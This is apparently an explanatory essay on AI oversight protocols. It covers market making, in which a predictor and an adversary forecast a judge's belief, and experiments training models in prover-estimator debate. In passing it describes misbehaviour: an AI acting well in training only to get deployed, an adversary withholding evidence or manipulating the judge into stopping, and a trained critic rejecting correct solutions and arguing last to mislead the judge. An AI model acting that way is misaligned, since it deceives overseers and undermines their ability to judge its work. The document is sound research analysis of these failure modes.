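In an example with invented figures, a town councillor judges how likely it is that an old bridge can safely carry heavy lorries. The predictor first expects the councillor to say 70 percent, because the bridge passed its last inspection. The adversary points out that the inspectors never looked at the foundations under water, and the prediction falls to 40 percent. The adversary then counters its own point by noting that a diver examined two of the three piers that year and found them sound, which raises the prediction to 55 percent. Nothing else the adversary can offer changes it. The councillor reads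 the arguments and says 55 percent.

The adversary's reward for each argument is the distance the prediction moves, in either direction. The predictor receives a penalty for every prediction that differs from the judge's final probability. The table uses squared error for this penalty, as in the Brier score.

| Stage | Prediction | Adversary's reward | Predictor's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any argument | 70% | – | 0.0225 |
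| After the inspection argument | 40% | 0.30 | 0.0225 |
| After the diver's report | 55% | 0.15 | 0 |
| After one more argument | 55% | 0 | 0 |

The first prediction was 15 points too high and the second 15 points too low. The predictor could have avoided both penalties by saying 55 percent from the start, so training pushes it to anticipate what else the judge might hear. If it predicts that the judge will also hear about the diver's report, it has no reason to drop to 40 percent when the inspection argument appears. The adversary then gains nothing by presenting that argument without the report.

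In prover-estimator debate, Alice loses if she says Bob's estimate is too low when it is too high. The adversary in market making has no side to defend, so it can argue both for and against the bridge in the same exchange.

### What the number forecasts

The 55 percent is a forecast of the councillor's opinion, so nobody's reward changes if the bridge collapses next year. It means that one judge ends up 55 percent sure, whereas the 75 percent in doubly-efficient debate meant that three in four people would say yes.

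The proposal takes its name from prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay a dollar if an event happens. A price of 70 cents for "yes" implies a 70 percent chance, and a "no" share costs 30 cents. A trader who could lower the true chance to 40 percent could buy "no" shares, lower the chance, and own shares worth 60 cents each. Traders can earn more the further they can move the chance. A stable price therefore suggests that nobody can move the chance any further, or that the price already reflects the expected change. In Hubinger's version, the "event" is the judge's belief, and the only way to influence it is to make an argument. A stable prediction is therefore the belief that the judge would hold after hearing every possible argument.

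Both AIs can be rewarded quickly, even for a forecast, because they are scored on the judge's final belief. On Friday, the concert organiser could state her final estimate of the chance of rain on Saturday, and both AIs would get their rewards that evening. But if she trusts a poor weather model and no argument changes her mind, the predictor does best by repeating that model's figure.

### Claimed advantages over two debaters

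With two debaters, the judge hears the best case for at most two positions. In market making, the adversary can raise any position that might change the judge's mind, so Hubinger expects the result to be closer to what the judge would believe after full reflection, though he said he didn't hold this view very strongly. For questions with more than two possible answers, the predictor can give a probability for every text the judge might write.

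He considers it more important that both models can be myopic, meaning each tries to do well only on the current step. An adversary that plans ahead could release its evidence in small pieces to increase the total movement in the judge's estimate. If the question is how many of a hundred tossed coins landed heads, revealing all the coins at once moves the estimate by about four heads on average. Revealing them one at a time moves it by half a head each time, for a total of fifty. Christiano had rejected a similar scheme by Katja Grace, in which a buyer pays a liar for every change of mind, because the liar would split up information this way.

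A debater, by contrast, has to plan several moves ahead. Hubinger worries about a system that behaves well in training only so that people will deploy it, and he wants to rule this out by checking that the system doesn't plan beyond the current debate. He thinks it would be easier to check that a model doesn't plan ahead at all. The predictor needs this check too, since a predictor that plans ahead could try to make the judge easier to predict. Market making would also require developers to make two different models safe, whereas a debate can use two copies of one model.

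### Adding a thousand numbers

A commenter on Hubinger's post argued that market making requires more of the judge than debate does. Suppose a judge can add only two numbers at a time and needs the sum of a thousand. In a debate, the AIs could keep halving the list, as they did when counting primes, and reach a single number in about ten rounds. In market making, the judge has no reason to believe what the adversary says about half the list, so the adversary would have to show the judge all 999 additions.

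Hubinger replied that the adversary could cite the predictor's own answers to smaller questions. The judge accepts only two kinds of argument:

- For a list with one number, the sum is that number.
- For a longer list, the predictor gives *x* for the first half and *y* for the second, so the sum is *x* + *y*.

If the predictor gives the wrong total for a one-number list, the adversary can earn a reward by showing the judge the number. A fully trained predictor therefore gets these lists right. It must then also get two-number lists right, because the adversary could expose any mistake by citing the correct totals of the two halves. The same reasoning extends to lists of four numbers, eight numbers and so on. The predictor eventually gives the right total for a list of a thousand numbers, and the judge has to check only one addition.

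The same technique works for much harder problems. *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, a follow-up post, lists market making under EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. EXP includes everything in PSPACE, the class listed for ordinary debate. Debate with cross-examination is listed under NEXP, which is at least as large as EXP. The post also moves several other training proposals up to EXP, so this result isn't unique to market making. If the AIs can refer to texts too long for the judge to read, market making works for every problem that a computer can solve at all.

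These results assume a perfectly trained predictor and a judge who follows a strategy designed for the problem. They don't show that the judge could recognise a wrong answer from an imperfect predictor. If the predictor has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of getting each addition wrong, it gets all 999 right only 37 percent of the time, and the adversary can cite its mistakes as evidence.

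The questions also have to get smaller at each step. The commenter's example was a predictor that outputs 2 for 8 − 5 and 8 for 2 + 5. Each answer supports the other, and a judge who can check only the algebra cannot tell that both are wrong. Hubinger thought the judge could in principle always insist on smaller questions. The commenter doubted that people could do this in practice, although some other argument might usually break the circle. In a debate, Bob can point out the circle if it fits in the transcript.

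### Arguments that persuade without being true

A prediction can also be stable because the judge is wrong and won't change their mind. Hubinger concedes that some false arguments may convince people more than any true one, even after they have heard every counterargument, which is a problem for debate too.

He hopes cross-examination will help. Each argument would come with a saved copy of the adversary that wrote it, which later versions could question or inspect. If the adversary invented the claim about the bridge inspection, a later version could expose the lie and earn a reward for moving the prediction back. The predictor would learn that lies get exposed, so they would stop changing its predictions. Cross-examination requires tools that can find a lie inside a model, and it doesn't help when the adversary misleads the judge with true statements.

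One commenter suggested that the adversary's first message could persuade the judge to take an extreme position and read nothing further. In the bridge example, the adversary would earn 0.70 by moving the judge's probability to zero. The prediction would then be perfectly stable, because the judge would not read any later argument that could correct it.

### Exchanges that never settle

The predictor's ability to anticipate arguments can also remove the adversary's incentive to make them. Suppose the predictor stays at 55 percent after the inspection argument because it has learned to expect the diver's report next. The adversary then gets no reward for supplying the report and may leave it out. Without the report, the judge ends up at 40 percent, so the predictor learns to expect 40 percent, and the adversary is again rewarded for supplying the report. Training could repeat this cycle indefinitely.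 A commenter on Hubinger's post raised the general problem that whenever the predictor becomes accurate, the adversary has an incentive to switch arguments. The only equilibrium may then be one in which the AIs choose at random and the predictor is right only some of the time.

In the hundred-coin example, both AIs can see all the coins, but the judge sees only those the adversary reveals and counts every other coin as half a head. If the adversary reveals one random coin in each of ten rounds, it earns just under 0.5 per round. The judge's final estimate is still wrong by almost four heads on average, although both AIs knew the answer from the start.

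Hubinger objected that this adversary isn't myopic. The commenter replied that even a reward for the current step alone could favour withholding information. If the adversary always reveals everything, the predictor learns to give the final answer immediately and the adversary gets no reward, whereas an unpredictable adversary gets some reward in every round. By Hubinger's definition, a myopic adversary takes the predictor as it is and ignores how its own habits have shaped the predictor. He admitted that nobody knows whether training can produce such an adversary. The commenter considered this a real disadvantage compared with debate, a zero-sum game whose equilibrium can be found with known methods.

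Some questions might settle only after far more argument than any question used in training. Another commenter imagined asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea, a question people have argued about for centuries without reaching a stable view. If every training exchange stopped after a fixed number of rounds, the predictor might forecast whatever the judge believed at that point. Hubinger would train until the prediction settles, but he said the predictor's behavior on a much harder question depends on facts about neural networks that researchers don't yet know.

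### Later versions and tests

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, extend market making to decisions of any kind and reward each contribution by how much it improved the judge's decision, as the judge sees it after hearing everything. With squared error, the inspection argument earns nothing under this rule, because it moved the judge from 70 to 40 percent, and both are equally far from the final 55. The diver's report earns 0.0225. Under Hubinger's rule, the misleading inspection argument earned twice as much as the diver's report.

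New copies of the AI can join the exchange until none expects to gain by adding anything. The number of copies has to be open-ended because the game isn't zero-sum, and a fixed group could collude to collect rewards. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh argue that, at equilibrium, only the first copy contributes, and that it picks the statement that looks most valuable among those no later copy could gain by challenging.

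This may exclude the best statement. In one example, the right decision is worth 1 more than the wrong one. A first statement points to the right decision, a second, which costs little, misleadingly refutes it, and a third that would answer the second costs 100. Defending a gain of 1 isn't worth 100, so the first statement never appears and the judge decides wrongly. The hope is to prove that the loss can't exceed the cost of defending the right answer, but this has not yet been proved.

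Experiments have tested only parts of the proposal. *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, Holmes's project for a 2024 course, showed that openly available language models could play both roles, but it didn't include the training step.

*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test with 16 language models on five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics. One copy of a model gave an answer and a probability, and another copy argued against it. The exchange ended after ten judgements, or earlier if the last three probabilities were within 20 points of one another. The Qwen models' final answers were on average 6 to 10 points more accurate than their first answers, depending on the question set. The GPT and Llama models gained less, and on questions about justice their average accuracy fell by about a point. Accuracy fell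 in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set.

These gains are weak evidence about Hubinger's proposal. There was no human judge, so the probability was the model's confidence in its own answer rather than a forecast of someone's belief. Nobody trained the models on the rewards, and the comparison with first answers doesn't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of thinking again. The stopping rule was also loose. It would count a model as settled if successive arguments moved its estimate from 45 to 55 to 65 percent, even though the estimate had crossed 50 percent and was still shifting by ten points with each argument.

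*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) offers a more relevant measure, which is how much a method favours a truthful AI over a deceptive one. Its demonstration experiment tested debate. No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a predictor and an adversary on the final beliefs of human judges.

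## Training small language models as prover and estimator

In *When Debate Fails*, Harvard researchers Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train both AIs in prover-estimator debate. They call their work the first end-to-end test of the protocol. The models learned almost nothing, and the researchers blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way language models learn.

No later experiment with the protocol appears to have been published by early October 2026. In the closely related *Trust but Verify* (2026), a verifier challenges the weak subclaims in a prover's argument, but it gives a final verdict and no probabilities.

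### How the experiment worked

The questions come from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Each debate is about the claim that a particular answer is correct. Alice, the prover, and Bob, the estimator, can both read the passage, and they take their usual turns until they reach a subclaim simple enough to check.

Alice and Bob start as copies of Llama 3.2, an openly available model, with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Guan and Hou later repeated the training with Llama models of three and eight billion parameters. Two larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, stand in for the human judge. They check each final subclaim several times, and the majority result counts.

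One iteration of training goes as follows:

1. Alice and Bob debate a batch of questions, three times each.
2. The larger models' verdicts label the subclaims as true or false, and training adjusts Bob to lower his Brier score on these labels.
3. In every fifth iteration, training also adjusts Alice by reinforcement learning. The method, called GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task and makes the better ones more likely.

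Alice's reward encourages her to find subclaims where Bob's estimate is wrong and to produce arguments that lead to correct answers. A penalty discourages her from moving too far from the original model. Bob gets more updates than Alice, as the equilibrium theorem implies he should.

### What the models learned

Guan and Hou first ran debates on 300 questions without training either model. Bob's Brier scores varied widely. A few were zero, the best possible score, only because Bob had failed to give a valid probability.

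With training, the highest spikes in Bob's score disappeared, but the score did not steadily improve. His accuracy stayed at around 60 percent. Guan and Hou don't report how many of the subclaims were true, so this may be no better than calling every subclaim true.

Alice's average reward was mostly negative. Alice's KL divergence, which measures how far a model's outputs have moved from the original's, stayed almost flat. Guan and Hou conclude that an untrained Alice would probably have behaved much the same. The larger models did little better, as Bob's scores still fluctuated and Alice's reward stayed close to zero. The largest model took four days to complete 120 iterations.

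A sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model shows how poor the arguments were. Alice's first subclaim didn't represent the claim it was supposed to support, and the next had no direct connection to the first. Bob's estimates were close to 50 percent at every level.

An estimate of 50 percent gives a Brier score of 0.25 whether the subclaim is true or false. If Bob can judge subclaims correctly only 60 percent of the time and is equally unsure about all of them, the best average score he can expect is 0.24. Guan and Hou average the untrained pair's scores over three debates at a time. If these contain six subclaims in total, chance moves the average by about 0.04, four times the possible improvement of 0.01. A graph of such averages can't show whether Bob has become better calibrated unless he also learns to understand the passage. If Bob stops making confident guesses, he no longer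 gets the very bad scores that come from confident mistakes, so the missing spikes could even be a sign of learning.

If Alice knew which of her subclaims were true, she could easily exploit Bob's estimate of 50 percent. She would call it too low for the true subclaims and too high for the false ones, and gain half the stake every time. Either Alice didn't know which were true, or she didn't learn to use what she knew. If she didn't know, the theory predicts that she should gain nothing from Bob's estimates.

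The negative rewards are harder to reconcile with the protocol. Under the rules of July 2026, Alice can always call Bob's number "about right" without losing any reward, and the opening reward can't be negative. So a prover whose average reward is negative either played for different rewards or failed to learn this simple way to avoid a loss.

### How far the setup matched the protocol

Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that experiments may need some flexibility, so they list four features that a practical version should keep. The table compares the experiment with these features.

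| Recommended feature | In the experiment |
|---|---|
| The prover splits the claim and chooses which subclaim to pursue | Present |
| In each round, the prover is rewarded for predicting the direction of the estimator's error | No such prediction described; the reward comes from labels |
| In the last round, the judge's answer tests the estimator's number | Present, but the estimator also learns from labels for earlier subclaims |
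| Training aims for an equilibrium with the prover as leader | The estimator gets five updates for each one of the prover's, but learns to match labels instead of lowering the prover's reward |

The last row matters most for Guan and Hou's conclusion. In the protocol, Bob loses exactly what Alice gains, but in the experiment he was trained on labelled examples instead. Alice hardly changed, so neither did the kind of subclaim Bob saw. He therefore had an ordinary supervised learning problem and still made little progress. Judging loosely worded statements about a long passage was probably too hard for a small model, especially with unreliable labels. The incentives of the debate game can't explain his lack of progress, because they played no part in his training.

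The labels may have been unreliable even if the larger models read well, because the verdict on the final subclaim also determines labels for the claims above it, according to Guan and Hou. In the letter game, the letter could be genuine even if the watermark was false, because only two of the three subclaims had to be true. A rule that applied the watermark verdict to the claim above it would label the letter a forgery and punish Bob for being right. When the final subclaim is unrelated to the original claim, whether it is true is no evidence about the answer.

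Alice had little opportunity to learn. She was updated every fifth iteration, so she received only twenty updates in a hundred iterations. GRPO also learns from differences between attempts, so she learns nothing from a question if all three debates about it earn the same reward. A flat KL divergence is not surprising given so few updates and a penalty for moving away from the original model.

The paper appeared on 23 June 2026, a month before the corrected theorem, so the guarantee it set out to test was wrong as stated. The correction changed the rules for how the stakes grow and which of Bob's probabilities Alice may dispute. The rewards in the experiment don't follow either version of these rules, so the correction would probably not have changed the results much.

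### A structural failure or a small model

Guan and Hou say their results don't refute prover-estimator debate, but they call the failure structural rather than a result of scale or their implementation of the protocol. They argue that the problems reinforce each other, because incoherent subclaims produce noisy labels, the noise spoils Bob's estimates, and bad estimates give Alice a reward she can't learn from.

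This loop is plausible and could also occur in larger models, but the experiment doesn't show that it would. The limitations Guan and Hou list include small models, little computing power, shallow debates and no direct training in how to split a claim, all of which are matters of scale or implementation. They also didn't test the protocol on obfuscated arguments, the problem it was designed to solve.

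Guan and Hou's abstract goes further and says that the agents converged to strategies that exploit the estimator's weaknesses or to equilibria that convey no information. But Alice barely changed and earned nothing, so it did not learn to exploit the estimator. Guan and Hou also describe two other systems for comparison, a single model that answers directly and an ordinary debate in which a challenger picks the subclaim. They report no results for either, and no accuracy on the original questions. Without these results, we can't tell whether using probabilities caused the failure, because ordinary debate might have failed in the same way.

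Existing theory does little to settle who is right. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* finds very little earlier work on learning in debate. In the two closest studies, debaters play the same game repeatedly and can call on a procedure that finds a good argument for them. Their average play over time then approaches an equilibrium. No comparable result covers a language model that has to discover its arguments by trial and error. Li and colleagues have doubts about training towards a leader-follower equilibrium, which gives some support to Guan and Hou's worry.

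Experiments with larger models suggest that training with debate rewards can improve a model's accuracy. *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes training on competition mathematics. One copy of a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters proposed a solution, another criticised it, and a Llama model with eight billion parameters judged. The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose during training, ending between the accuracy of a model trained to persuade the judge without an opponent and that of a model trained on the correct answers. The researchers caution that they ran this comparison only once and had put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the model without an opponent.

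The critic in that experiment learned to attack every solution in harsh language, including correct ones. In the longer version of the debate, it first agreed with the proposer and then called the solution wrong in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The researchers blame the rules, which reward the critic for every rejection.

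Prover-estimator debate should discourage this behaviour, because Bob loses by giving low probabilities to true claims that have stable arguments. In the letter game, he lost 0.222 on average when he called a genuine letter certainly false. Nobody has tested whether a trained model would respond to that penalty.

Whether debate works can also depend on how capable the models are. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate improved on a single persuasive AI only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. Guan and Hou's judges were much stronger than their debaters, so this threshold doesn't apply directly to their experiment. But if similar thresholds exist for provers and estimators, testing models of one, three and eight billion parameters could miss them.

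### Whether arguing models give usable probabilities

Even a capable model may state bad probabilities when it argues. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten language models hold 60 debates on policy questions. After each of three speeches, both debaters privately stated their chance of winning. The average should be 50 percent, since exactly one side wins, but it rose from 72.9 percent after the first speech to 83.3 percent after the last. In 61.7 percent of the debates, both sides ended at least 75 percent sure of winning.

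If every debater had stated the average confidence, their Brier score would have worsened from 0.30 to 0.36 over the debate. They could have scored 0.25 by saying 50 percent throughout. The models were overconfident even against copies of themselves, where their confidence rose from 64.1 to 75.2 percent. When told that their chance of winning was exactly 50 percent, they started at that figure on average but finished at 57.1 percent.

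The AI judges often disagreed with one another and sometimes with their own earlier verdicts, but this finding doesn't depend on who won the debates. It also doesn't show that a model would make a bad estimator, because Prasad and Nguyen asked debaters about their own success, whereas Bob gives probabilities for someone else's subclaims and has no answer of his own to defend. The result is more worrying for designs in which the AI that defends an answer also has to state how likely that answer is to be right.

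Some of the overconfidence is easy to remove. When Prasad and Nguyen told the models to think about how their opponent could win, confidence rose by only about 3 points over the debate, compared with 10 or 11 in most of the other experiments.

Other researchers train or correct calibration separately. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) compares two models' confidence when they disagree. Without correction, the confidence scores often failed to show which model was right. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach models to state their confidence accurately and to take other models' stated confidence into account.

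That work uses whole numbers from 0 to 10, as does *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026). That scale may be enough for choosing between two answers, but prover-estimator debate needs finer distinctions. In the factoring example, Bob has to move from 90 to 99 and then to 99.9 percent. On a 0-to-10 scale, he would have to round both 99 and 99.9 percent to certainty, and Alice could exploit the rounding error.

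Researchers could read the probabilities from inside the models, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest, instead of asking the models to state them. They could then compare Alice's with Bob's at each step of her argument. Reading them internally would also have prevented the invalid outputs in Guan and Hou's experiment. But *The Confident Liar* (2026) notes that these internal probabilities, though informative, are not well calibrated by default. They may also differ from a model's stated confidence, particularly on tasks with several steps of reasoning.

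### Results that would count for or against the theory

Guan and Hou propose a sensible order for further work. Researchers would first use subclaims that a program can check, such as whether a quotation appears in the passage. They would then collect coherent arguments and train Bob on them until his estimates improve on new subclaims. They would train Alice only after that, first against a fixed Bob and then against one who is still learning. Tests with hidden flaws would come last.

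The factoring debate would suit the last of these steps because researchers can label every subclaim correctly if they build the numbers from known primes. Suppose both models receive the result of a primality test, and Alice uses ten intervals as before. Bob should learn to estimate 90 percent for each interval, which gives a Brier score of 0.09. Until he does, Alice can exploit his estimates. If her gains disappear as he learns and she stops calling composite numbers prime, that would be the first experimental support for the soundness guarantee. If Bob can't learn such a simple pattern from perfect labels and thousands of updates, Guan and Hou's claim of a structural problem would look much stronger.

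Completeness needs a different test, with true answers that have stable arguments and an Alice who demonstrably knows whether her subclaims are true. With three subclaims, a majority rule and one round of splitting, an honest Alice earns at least 0.444. If she answers only 80 percent of the questions correctly, a good enough Bob can limit her to 0.356 plus a small margin. Researchers could stop training such an Alice and train several new Bobs against her. If none of them could bring her payoff down to about 0.356, the theorem would still be true, because it guarantees only that a suitable Bob exists, but it would be of little use to developers, who have to find him by training.
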